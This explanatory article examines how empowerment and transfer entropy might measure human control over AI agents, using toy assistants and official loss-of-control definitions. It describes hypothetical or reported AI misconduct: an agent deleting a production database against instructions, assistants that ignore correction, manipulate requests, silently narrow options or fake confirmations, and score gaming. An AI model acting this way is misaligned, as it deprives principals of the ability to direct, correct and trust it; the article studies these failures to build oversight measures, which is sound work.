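# Information-theoretic definitions of human control over AI agents

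## What would it mean for a human to be in control of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by choosing its own actions. It may run programs, send messages, spend money or move a robot, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An agent's principal is the human or humans it acts for. Legislators, AI companies and safety researchers often ask that principals remain in control of their agents. But "in control" has no agreed mathematical meaning, which makes it hard to check whether an agent leaves its principal in control, or to train one that does.

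Four existing quantities look like candidates for a definition. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one process helps to predict another. Channel capacity is the most information that a link can carry. In engineering, a system has controllability if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. To judge whether any of these fits, we first need an idea of what human control is, and the obvious place to look for one is the policy debate on "loss of control".

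### Official definitions of "loss of control"

Two definitions of loss of control have particular official standing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, uses a broader definition. Its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The European Commission considers that chapter relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

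Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two definitions and found that they classify some past failures differently. In one case, a coding agent wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Code's definition arguably covers this case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The Safety Report's does not, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues used the report's 2025 wording, which required "no clear path to regaining control", and noted that it left unclear whether control counts as lost when regaining it is possible but extremely costly. The 2026 wording includes such cases, but it still excludes the database deletion.

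Other definitions vary more widely. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines loss of control to include any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this includes a chatbot that answers in the wrong language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the "no clear path" condition and covers both people who passively cede control and AI systems that actively undermine it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This combines two abilities, and someone can have either without the other. A meteorologist, for example, can predict a storm but not steer it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed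 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found that definitions also differ in how quickly control is lost, from a powerful AI suddenly breaking out of a laboratory to a dependence that builds up over years.

A more basic problem is that many of these definitions use the word "control" to explain loss of control. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", and that in general use the term simply means the opposite of control. Definitions like these therefore depend on how control is defined.

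### Setting goals and attaining them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even lengthy discussions of loss of control do not first establish what people would lose. They propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states.

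Each qualification rules something out. Aiming to travel faster than light does not put anyone in control, because the goal is not attainable. A lottery winner was not in control of the draw, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win. Humanity is not in control of the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, and Chin and colleagues exclude goals that are a foregone conclusion. This last exclusion matters a good deal for AI agents. If an assistant would have delivered the same thing whatever its principal wanted, the principal was not in control, even if they happened to get what they wanted.

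Chin and colleagues define control to include choosing the goal and being able to change it later, because a person who cannot change course has lost some control even if the original plan succeeds. Engineering definitions usually take the goal as given. For example, the theory of thermostats explains how to hold a room near 20 °C, but not why someone would choose that temperature. Chin and colleagues add three other requirements: a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the plan (called "requisite variety" in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms); and sub-goals that do not conflict with the main goal.

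Some social theorists deny that there is any control to define. Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that an outsider can only perturb a complex system, never command it, and they recommend "attunement" instead of control. Chin and colleagues seem right to reply that attunement would involve observing the system, shaping its conditions and perturbing it, which is very close to what they mean by control.

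The definition from Chin and colleagues has two weaknesses as a basis for measurement. It deliberately leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to context, but a measure needs a definite list of goals and a number for reliability. It is also very broad. A drought takes away a farmer's ability to attain goals just as an AI might, and Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. So measuring an AI agent's effect on a person's control requires holding the person and the world fixed and varying only the agent.

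### Control over the AI and control over the world

Chin and colleagues distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to influence the world in the ways one wants. Either can occur without the other, though writers on AI often mean the first and assume that the second follows. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry after a great harvest. Similarly, a perfectly obedient assistant is of little use to a principal who lacks the money or the legal right to do anything worth asking for.

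A train passenger is in the opposite position and reaches the city without any control over the driver. Chin and colleagues' framework allows for such cases. It does not require humans to have control over AI systems, so long as humans keep control of the things they care about. But the passenger depends on the driver keeping to the timetable. If the driver might one day prefer another destination, the passenger will want a brake, and a definition based only on past arrivals would not have revealed that risk.

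Having control is also different from using it. A driver with both hands off the wheel still has the power to turn. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) includes this difference in its mathematics. One of its quantities scores a situation by the greatest influence that any behaviour could give the human. The paper stresses that this best behaviour is used only for scoring and is not a claim about how the human will act. Other quantities in the paper depend on a particular way of behaving.

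Measures of power and measures of exercise are both useful, as passive loss of control shows. The Safety Report uses that term for wide adoption of AI undermining human control through over-reliance. People who let an AI make every decision may keep the full formal power to overrule it but never do so. A measure of power would then stay the same, while a measure of exercise would fall towards zero. The two measures also need different evidence, because exercise is behaviour that can be recorded, whereas power depends on what would have happened if the person had asked for something else, which an ordinary log of events does not contain.

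### Three tests for a measure

A mathematical definition of control is useful only if it detects the ways an AI agent could take control away. Three of these ways are important enough to use as tests.

Human control depends partly on whether the AI accepts correction. A corrigible AI lets its principal correct, redirect or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Several researchers have tried to define corrigibility formally, and the EU Code's phrase "direct, modify, or shut down" describes much the same thing. In Chin and colleagues' terms, correcting an AI means re-setting a goal partway through. A good measure of control should drop when an AI would no longer accept correction, before anyone needs to correct it.

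Manipulation of the principal is harder to classify. An AI could follow every instruction and still determine what those instructions are by influencing the beliefs of the person who gives them. In the Code's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, "harmful manipulation" is a systemic risk separate from loss of control, and it concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Chin and colleagues instead treat interference with goal-setting as one way people lose control. Their view seems better, because if the AI has picked the goals, the principal is not in control even when the AI obeys. But honest advice also changes what people ask for, so a measure of control that fell whenever an AI influenced a request would count good advice as a loss of control, just like manipulation.

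Finally, a person can lose options without being refused anything. Suppose a travel assistant stops listing trains. Its user chooses one of the listed flights and gets it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that human control can erode through many "individually unremarkable" transfers to AI agents, and the missing trains are an example. A good measure of control should fall when the range of things a person could obtain shrinks, even if the person never notices and every request they make succeeds.

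### Information in bits

Three of the four candidate measures come from information theory, so a few definitions are unavoidable.

A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. For example, an AI agent's policy might be to deliver what a person requests with 90% probability, and otherwise to deliver something else at random. A person also has a policy, which determines the request they make for each goal they might have.

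Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify one of them. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, because asking about the most likely outcomes first takes 1.75 questions on average. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

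Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a person presses one of four buttons, each equally often, and a lamp shows only whether the button was in the left pair or the right pair. Seeing the lamp reduces an observer's uncertainty about the button from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamp carries as much information about the button as the button does about the lamp. It also depends only on probabilities, not on what the buttons do or whether anyone likes the result.

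A channel is any link that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input:

C = max I(X; Y), where the maximum runs over all distributions p(x).

As an example, take a person who requests one of four outcomes from an unreliable assistant. The assistant delivers the right outcome 90 per cent of the time. In the other 10 per cent it delivers one of the three wrong outcomes, each equally often. Somebody who knows the request is then uncertain about the delivery on two counts. Whether an error occurs is worth 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 90–10 chance. Which wrong outcome turns up is worth log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, but that uncertainty arises only a tenth of the time, so it adds 0.158 bits on average. The delivery itself has at most 2 bits of entropy, and it has exactly 2 when the person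 requests all four outcomes equally often. Since mutual information is symmetric, one can subtract from that side:

C = 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 ≈ 1.37 bits.

An error rate of 10 per cent therefore reduces the capacity by almost a third. The loss is this large because the assistant does not flag its errors. If it flagged each failure and delivered nothing in those cases, the capacity would fall by only a tenth.

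Because the definition takes a maximum, capacity measures how much control the person has available, whether or not they use all of it. Suppose the person requests only outcomes 1 and 2, equally often, from the same assistant. The mutual information between request and delivery is then about 0.73 bits, but the capacity is still 1.37 bits because the person could have asked for the other two outcomes.

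### Five example assistants

We can compare all the measures by applying them to the same small example, which is simple enough to work out by hand. The example was invented for this comparison.

A person has one of four goals, each with probability 1/4. Goal 1 is to get outcome 1, goal 2 is to get outcome 2, and so on. The person requests one of the four outcomes, and the assistant then delivers one. This makes a chain with two links. The person's policy governs the first, from goal to request, and the assistant's policy governs the second, from request to outcome. The assistant comes in five versions.

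| Assistant | What the person requests, given goal 1, 2, 3, 4 | What the assistant delivers, given request 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ignores | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Scrambles | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| Persuades | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Narrows | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

The obeying assistant is the benchmark. The ignoring assistant fails the test of correction because it delivers outcome 1 whatever the person requests. The scrambling assistant responds to every request but always delivers something other than what the person asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a similar case, an interface rewired so that every goal yields the wrong outcome.

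The persuading assistant would deliver any outcome the person requested, but it first talks them into requesting outcome 1. Here the table uses the goal the person had before the conversation. The persuasion may also have changed what the person wants, which would affect how bad the case is. The narrowing assistant silently turns requests 3 and 4 into requests 1 and 2. A person with goal 1 or 2 gets what they asked for and has no reason to suspect anything.

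This case is deliberately simple. It has one round and no noise, and the person assumes the assistant will deliver the outcome they request. They do not know that the scrambling assistant delivers outcome 1 to anyone who requests outcome 4. With more rounds, people could learn how an assistant responds to requests, and the assistant could also change its behaviour.

Even in one round, the ignoring assistant and the persuading assistant both deliver outcome 1 every time, so an observer who saw only the outcomes could not tell them apart. But if the person had asked for outcome 3, only the persuading assistant would have delivered it.

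## What does empowerment measure?

Empowerment distinguishes the ignoring assistant from the persuading one because it measures what someone's actions could bring about rather than what they did bring about. Researchers developed it for animals and robots, and "the agent" in their formulas is whoever acts. To measure human control, we treat the person as the agent and the AI as part of the surroundings the person acts on.

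### A measure without goals

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment to guide organisms and robots that have no particular task. Designers of adaptive systems usually write a utility function, which scores how good a situation is, but they need a new one for each system and task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single function that would suit any body in any surroundings. They pointed out that animals seek dominance, people and states seek money and power, and players of board games such as Othello do well to keep many moves available. Each of these lets someone do many different things later, whatever they turn out to want. The paper's rule of thumb is therefore to keep your options open, all else being equal.

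Leaving out goals is also attractive for measuring human control, because an AI agent often does not know what its principal wants, and the principal may not know yet either. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. There is also some evidence that empowerment matches how control feels. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better at a control task when their empowerment was high.

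### The definition

Suppose an agent takes n actions in a row and then looks at the result. Its empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence of actions to that final observation. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, restate the definition in a form that includes the starting point. In slightly simpler notation, it is

E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s), where the maximum runs over all distributions p(a₁, …, aₙ).

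Here s is the starting situation, and empowerment can differ between situations. A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and each complete sequence is one input to the channel. Sₙ is what the agent's sensors show after the last action. The channel is the probability of each final observation given each sequence of actions, and it is determined by the world. The maximum is taken over the ways the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment is calculated for the most informative one.

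Klyubin and colleagues illustrate empowerment with two simple cases. An agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same observation has no control, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that can reliably bring about either of two states, and can tell them apart, has 1 bit of empowerment.

The probabilities in the channel have to be causal. Suppose an assistant orders lunch at eleven each day by guessing from its user's habits, and at noon the user requests that same meal. The mutual information between requests and meals is high, but the requests have no effect. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, which means setting the action from outside and observing what follows. If the user asked for something unusual at noon, the same meal would arrive anyway, so the user's empowerment over lunch is zero.

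### Counting outcomes when nothing is random

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions leads to one outcome with certainty. Someone who knows the actions then has no uncertainty left about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, which gives

E = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach).

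Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid, which can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits wherever it stands. An immovable box on the grid blocks some paths, so empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome. The formula is the same in every case, so the differences come entirely from how the world responds.

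Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, halving the number of reachable outcomes always reduces it by 1 bit, whether the number falls from a million to half a million or from two to one.

### Computing empowerment when outcomes are uncertain

Counting no longer works when there is noise, because different actions can lead to overlapping sets of outcomes. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto each published in 1972. It starts with a guess at the best distribution over actions and repeatedly improves it.

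Suppose someone can ask an assistant for tea or coffee. If they ask for tea, they always get tea, but if they ask for coffee, they get coffee half the time and tea the other half.

1. Start with any distribution that gives every action some probability. Here, let the person request tea and coffee equally often. (An action that starts at zero stays at zero, so the algorithm would never consider it.)
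2. Work out how often each outcome occurs overall. Tea arrives three quarters of the time and coffee one quarter.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes depart from that overall pattern, using d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [p(s | a) / p(s)]. A request for tea scores log₂ (1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. A request for coffee scores ½ log₂ (0.5/0.75) + ½ log₂ (0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.208 bits.
4. Average the scores, weighted by how often the person takes each action. This gives the current estimate of the capacity, about 0.311 bits.
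5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Tea rises to 0.536 and coffee falls to 0.464. Go back to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

| Round | Probability of requesting coffee | Score of a tea request | Score of a coffee request | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
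| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The search ends when both actions have the same score, because shifting probability from one to the other would no longer help. The exact capacity is log₂ 1.25, so the person has the equivalent of one and a quarter reliable outcomes, which is a fair description of someone who can count on tea but has only an even chance of getting coffee. But you can't tell the odds of getting a particular drink from this number. Capacity measures how much information someone could send over many uses of a channel, and a person who wants one cup of coffee uses it only once.

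The pattern of errors matters as well as their frequency. In *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, Capdepuy (2010) calculates a capacity of about 0.19 bits for a channel that has two possible inputs and swaps one for the other a quarter of the time, whichever was sent. Someone who asked the tea-and-coffee assistant for each drink equally often would also get the wrong drink a quarter of the time, but the capacity is higher because coffee arrives only if the person asked for it.

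### Fixed plans and feedback

The original formula assumes an open-loop plan, in which the agent chooses all n actions at the start and carries them out without observing what happens along the way. Capdepuy extended it to closed-loop behaviour, in which later actions can depend on earlier results. The extended version maximises over rules for reacting to those results, and it replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only influence running forward in time. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) treats this more general version as the appropriate starting point.

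Human control seems to need the closed-loop version, because correcting an AI means reacting to what it has done. The assistant that delivers the wrong outcome 10 per cent of the time has a capacity of 1.37 bits. Suppose the person gets a second turn, in which they can keep what they received or make another request. Under a fixed plan the extra turn adds nothing, because only the last request counts and it fails as often as any other. But someone who looks at the delivery and asks again only if it is wrong ends up with the wrong outcome 1 per cent of the time, and their choice of what to aim for carries about 1.90 bits to the final outcome. A measure based on fixed plans would miss most of the benefit of being able to correct mistakes.

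*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. In its simulation, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge with deadly water on both sides, and wind sometimes pushes it to a random neighbouring cell. Empowerment calculated from fixed plans dipped in the middle of the bridge because so many plans ended in the water. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment would therefore never reach the open space on the far side. Empowerment calculated with feedback rose steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two versions gave identical values.

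Tiomkin and colleagues' feedback measure can credit a person with control they don't have, because it counts what the agent sees along the way, as well as its actions, as input to the channel. Suppose a coin toss in the first step decides the final outcome, and the person can only watch. The measure gives the person 1 bit because the toss predicts the outcome perfectly, although nothing they do makes any difference. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that a purer version would count only the effect of the actions, but they kept the observations so that a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm could compute the result. Capdepuy's version correctly gives the spectator zero.

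### How far ahead to look

The number of steps n is the horizon, and a short horizon can be badly misleading. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent locked in a small room has the same empowerment as one in an open field, as long as no wall blocks its next step.

A very long horizon causes a different problem. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough time can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and gives it no reason to prefer one position over another. Salge and colleagues call this problem of all-powerful agents the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods." Long horizons also take a lot of computation, since with five actions per step there are nearly ten million possible ten-step sequences.

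The theory does not determine the right horizon. *AvE* (2020), which proposes assistants that increase a person's empowerment, treats it as a setting for the designer to choose. For AI agents, this choice is partly a judgement about which losses of control matter. With a three-day horizon, an assistant's decision to spend its user's savings on a lavish weekend would count as a gain if it increased what the user could do until Sunday, even if it reduced what they could do for the next ten years.

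### What the person can see and what they know

Klyubin and colleagues measure an agent's influence on its own sensors, so their version of empowerment is perceived control. If the agent on the grid can push the box but cannot see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits at every position, as if there were no box. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options both "available and visible" to an organism. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in their work on human power, instead measure influence on the state of the world.

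Tiomkin and colleagues consider this distinction conceptually irrelevant to their discussion, and in many simulations the sensors show everything that matters. The distinction is much more important when a person acts on and observes the world through an AI agent. For example, a booking assistant might display a convincing confirmation for whichever of four trips its user requests, but never book anything. The user would have 2 bits of empowerment over the screen but none over where they will actually travel. When empowerment is used to measure human control, the outcome should therefore be the state of the world.

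The person's observations still matter because they limit how the person can react. The best approach is probably to measure outcomes in the world but let the person respond only to what they can observe. A drawback is that this also counts effects nobody would notice or care about, such as which of two identical servers handles a request.

Empowerment also depends on what the person knows at the start. Capdepuy considers an agent that controls one input of an XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. The environment sets the other input at random. An agent that knows the environment's input can choose the output, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. Without that knowledge it has none, because the output is equally random whatever it chooses. The same applies to an assistant that does the opposite of what its user asks on randomly chosen days. The user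 has full control if they know which kind of day it is, and none if they don't. Calculating empowerment as if the person knew the full state of the system, including the AI's internal state, can therefore greatly overstate their control.

### Holding the AI's policy fixed

To apply empowerment to a human and an AI together, we have to decide what may vary in the maximisation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let the human's behaviour vary and treat the AI's policy as part of the channel. If the human takes action a in state s, and the AI takes action b with probability π(b | s), then the probability that the next state is s′ is

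p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the AI's actions b.

P describes how the world responds to both actions. The sum averages over the AI's possible actions, leaving a channel from the human's action to the next state. In this model the human and the AI act at the same time, so the AI cannot respond to a request until the next step. In the example of the five assistants, the request comes first and the AI's policy depends on it directly.

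We hold the AI's whole policy fixed, including its responses to requests that nobody has made. If the maximum also ran over the AI's policy, the assistant that ignores requests would score 2 bits, because some other policy would have obeyed. The score would then measure what the human could do with an ideal assistant, not with the one they have. If we fixed only the AI's actions, an obedient assistant that happened to deliver outcome 1 would look the same as one that always delivers it.

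### What could happen and what does happen

The behaviour that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate the score, and it can be behaviour that no one with a purpose would choose. In the drinks example, the person would have to request coffee at random exactly 40 per cent of the time, whatever they wanted to drink. Lucas and Precup searched a small test world with two states and two actions for the policy that sends the most information from actions to states. That policy chooses between the actions with equal probability in one state, and with probabilities of one third and two thirds in the other.

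*Effective empowerment* uses the behaviour that actually occurs instead of taking the maximum over possible behaviours. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) defines it as the mutual information between the human's current action and the state a random number of steps later, given how the human and the AI actually act. The paper sums this over time, with less weight on later steps. In a single round, effective empowerment is the mutual information between the request and the outcome. It can never exceed empowerment, because the actual behaviour is one of those the maximum is taken over.

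The change is largely practical, because researchers can sample what people do now but not what they would do under a cleverer policy. Effective empowerment also has the advantage of reflecting how a person actually behaves, whereas empowerment fully counts options they would never use.

Effective empowerment has a serious drawback as a measure of control. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which applies the idea to assistants that suggest text, uses the fact that effective empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the person's actions. A predictable person therefore always scores low. Someone who asks for coffee every morning and always gets it has an effective empowerment of zero, even if the assistant would have brought anything else on request. A toddler hitting buttons at random would score higher, but it would be strange to conclude that the toddler has more control.

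### Scores for the five assistants

For each of the five example assistants, the person's request determines the outcome, so we can find the empowerment by counting the outcomes that the four possible requests can produce. For effective empowerment, we use the requests people actually make, with all four goals equally likely.

| Assistant | Outcomes the person could obtain | Empowerment (bits) | Effective empowerment (bits) |
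|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ignores | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambles | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuades | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Narrows | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Empowerment gives sensible results for the ignoring and narrowing assistants. The ignoring assistant scores zero even when its user wants outcome 1 and is satisfied. The narrowing assistant loses one bit even if nobody ever requests outcomes 3 and 4. Here empowerment does better than effective empowerment, which can fail to reflect the missing options. If all the users wanted outcome 1 or outcome 2, equally often, effective empowerment would be 1 bit with both the obeying and the narrowing assistant.

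Empowerment clearly fails as a measure of control in the case of the scrambling assistant, which scores as high as the obeying assistant but gives everyone something they did not ask for. The formula assumes that the person knows the scrambling pattern, which would give them complete control because they could request outcome 4 to get outcome 1. The person in the example does not know the pattern. Treating it as unknown does not solve the problem. If the person thought that the assistant might shift their request by zero, one, two or three places, all equally likely, their empowerment would be zero even with the obeying assistant, because a shift of zero places is one of the possibilities. The two assistants differ in whether the outcome matches the person's goal, but Klyubin and colleagues set out to define empowerment without referring to goals.

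The persuading assistant also gets the full score, because the channel starts at the request. Nothing that happens before the request affects the score, including a conversation that talks three people out of four into asking for something they did not originally want. The maximum still includes requests for outcomes 2, 3 and 4, which the persuaded person will not make. The score is partly justified, because the person can still ask for something else, just as they could after honest advice. Effective empowerment falls to zero, but it would also be zero if the advice had been honest and everyone had agreed with it, or if everyone had wanted outcome 1 from the beginning.

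## What does transfer entropy measure?

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series of events improves predictions of another, such as how much a person's past requests improve predictions of an AI agent's deliveries. It is easier to obtain than empowerment because it needs only a record of the two series, while empowerment depends on what would follow from every request a person could make, including requests they never make. Transfer entropy is common in neuroscience and economics, and some researchers now apply it to people and robots.

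### Improving a prediction

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) introduced transfer entropy to fix a shortcoming of mutual information. Two series can share a lot of information without influencing each other, because they have a common history or respond to the same input. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it gives no direction. Comparing one series with a delayed copy of the other supplies a direction, but it still confuses exchange with shared history. Schreiber's solution was to start from a prediction that already uses a series' own past and measure how much the other series adds to it. For influence running from X to Y, this gives

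Transfer entropy from X to Y measures how much the past of X reduces uncertainty about the current value of Y when the past of Y is already known: T(X → Y) = I(past of X; Yₜ | past of Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y, past of X).

The first entropy is the uncertainty about Y's next value for someone who knows Y's past. The second is the uncertainty that remains if they also know X's past. The analyst chooses how many past steps to include. With too few steps of Y, information already in Y's past can look like a transfer from X.

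Suppose a person chooses between two lunches each day, and an assistant always delivers the chosen one. The person repeats the previous day's choice 90% of the time and chooses each lunch equally often overall. The mutual information between request and delivery is 1 bit, but the transfer entropy is only 0.469 bits. The last delivery already predicts the next one fairly well, so the request only adds information about whether the person has changed their mind. If the person repeated their choices more often, the transfer entropy would fall towards zero, even though the assistant still obeyed every request.

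Schreiber applied transfer entropy to heart and breathing rates recorded from a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Over a considerable range of resolutions, transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing rate than in the other direction, whereas delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions. He added that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger. Requests and deliveries could also share such a trigger.

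### Granger causality

Transfer entropy is similar to Granger causality, an older idea from economics. X "Granger-causes" Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than Y's past alone. To test this, an analyst fits one linear regression that predicts Y from its own past and a second that also includes the past of X. The measure of Granger causality is the logarithm of the ratio between the two regressions' error variances.

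Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that for variables with a joint normal distribution this number is exactly twice the transfer entropy, if both use natural logarithms. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) restates the relation in bits:

T(X → Y) = ½ log₂ (error variance without X / error variance with X).

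If adding a person's instructions to the regression cuts the error variance to a quarter, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. For other kinds of data the two measures can differ, because transfer entropy also picks up relationships that a linear regression misses. Both measure prediction rather than physical causation. Barnett and colleagues point out that identifying a system's physical causes unambiguously requires disturbing the system and watching the consequences.

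### Directed information

Directed information adds up influence over a whole exchange. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace it to work by Hans Marko in the 1960s on communication that runs both ways. Marko applied his theory to the behaviour of two monkeys and identified a "dictator" pattern, in which one animal generated more new information than the other and also transmitted more. James Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990:

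I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i = 1 to n.

Each term resembles a transfer entropy, except that it includes Xᵢ, the value of X in the current step, while transfer entropy uses only earlier values of X. If a log of requests and deliveries puts each request in the same time step as its delivery, and every round is independent, earlier requests give no information about the current delivery, so the transfer entropy is zero even with a perfectly obedient assistant. We therefore count each request as one step earlier than its delivery.

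Directed information obeys a conservation law, which Abel and colleagues credit to Massey and Massey (2005):

I(Xⁿ; Yⁿ) = I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹ → Xⁿ).

The total mutual information between two sequences is the influence of X on Y plus the influence of earlier values of Y on X. Suppose an assistant delivers whatever its user requests, and with each delivery suggests one of four things to request next, at random. The user chooses the first request freely from the same four, then follows every suggestion. Over ten rounds, the user's requests and the assistant's output share 20 bits. The first request accounts for the 2 bits that run from the user to the assistant. The other 18 run from the assistant to the user, a direction that matters for detecting manipulation. Checking only whether deliveries match requests would miss this influence, because they always match.

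Under the law, the human's influence and the AI's influence add up to the total that occurred. That total isn't fixed, so both can increase when the human and the AI interact more.

### Scores for the five assistants

Suppose each of the five example assistants serves its user over many independent rounds, with a new goal each time. Past deliveries then do not help predict the next one, and the request fully determines it. The transfer entropy from requests to outcomes is the difference between the two columns of uncertainty below.

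| Assistant | Uncertainty about the outcome, given past outcomes (bits) | Uncertainty once the request is known (bits) | Transfer entropy per round (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ignores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambles | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Persuades | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrows | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Earlier deliveries do not affect later requests here, so directed information gives the same scores as transfer entropy. Transfer entropy's scores also match those for effective empowerment, because both measures use the requests that people actually make. So, like effective empowerment, transfer entropy does not distinguish the scrambling assistant from the obeying one, or the persuading assistant from the ignoring one.

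### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose an AI agent proposes one payment a day, and a supervisor can block any of them by pressing a button. If she blocks none for a year, her decisions are constant and cannot help predict the payments, so the transfer entropy from her decisions to the payments is zero. It would also be zero if the button were disconnected. Her empowerment over each payment, however, is 1 bit if the button works and zero if it is disconnected.

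The score can also rise because the agent's proposals get worse. If the supervisor blocks one payment in a hundred, at unpredictable times, and the agent always complies, the transfer entropy is about 0.08 bits a day. If she blocks half of them, also unpredictably, it is 1 bit a day. An agent whose proposals are so poor that she has to block half of them would therefore appear to give her about twelve times as much control. Training an agent to increase the score could reward it for making bad proposals.

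A supervisor who never blocks anything scores zero, whether she has stopped reading the proposals or reads every one carefully and agrees with it. One might defend the low score in the first case because transfer entropy measures the exercise of control, but the score can't distinguish that case from the second.

Like effective empowerment, transfer entropy stays at 1 bit when the narrowing assistant removes outcomes 3 and 4 from a person who only ever wants outcomes 1 and 2, equally often. Even if the person wanted outcome 3 on one day in a hundred, losing it would lower the score by only about 0.07 bits. Transfer entropy weights options by how often they are used, so it undervalues options that are rarely needed but important, such as an emergency exit. A change that small would also be hard to establish statistically from a limited log.

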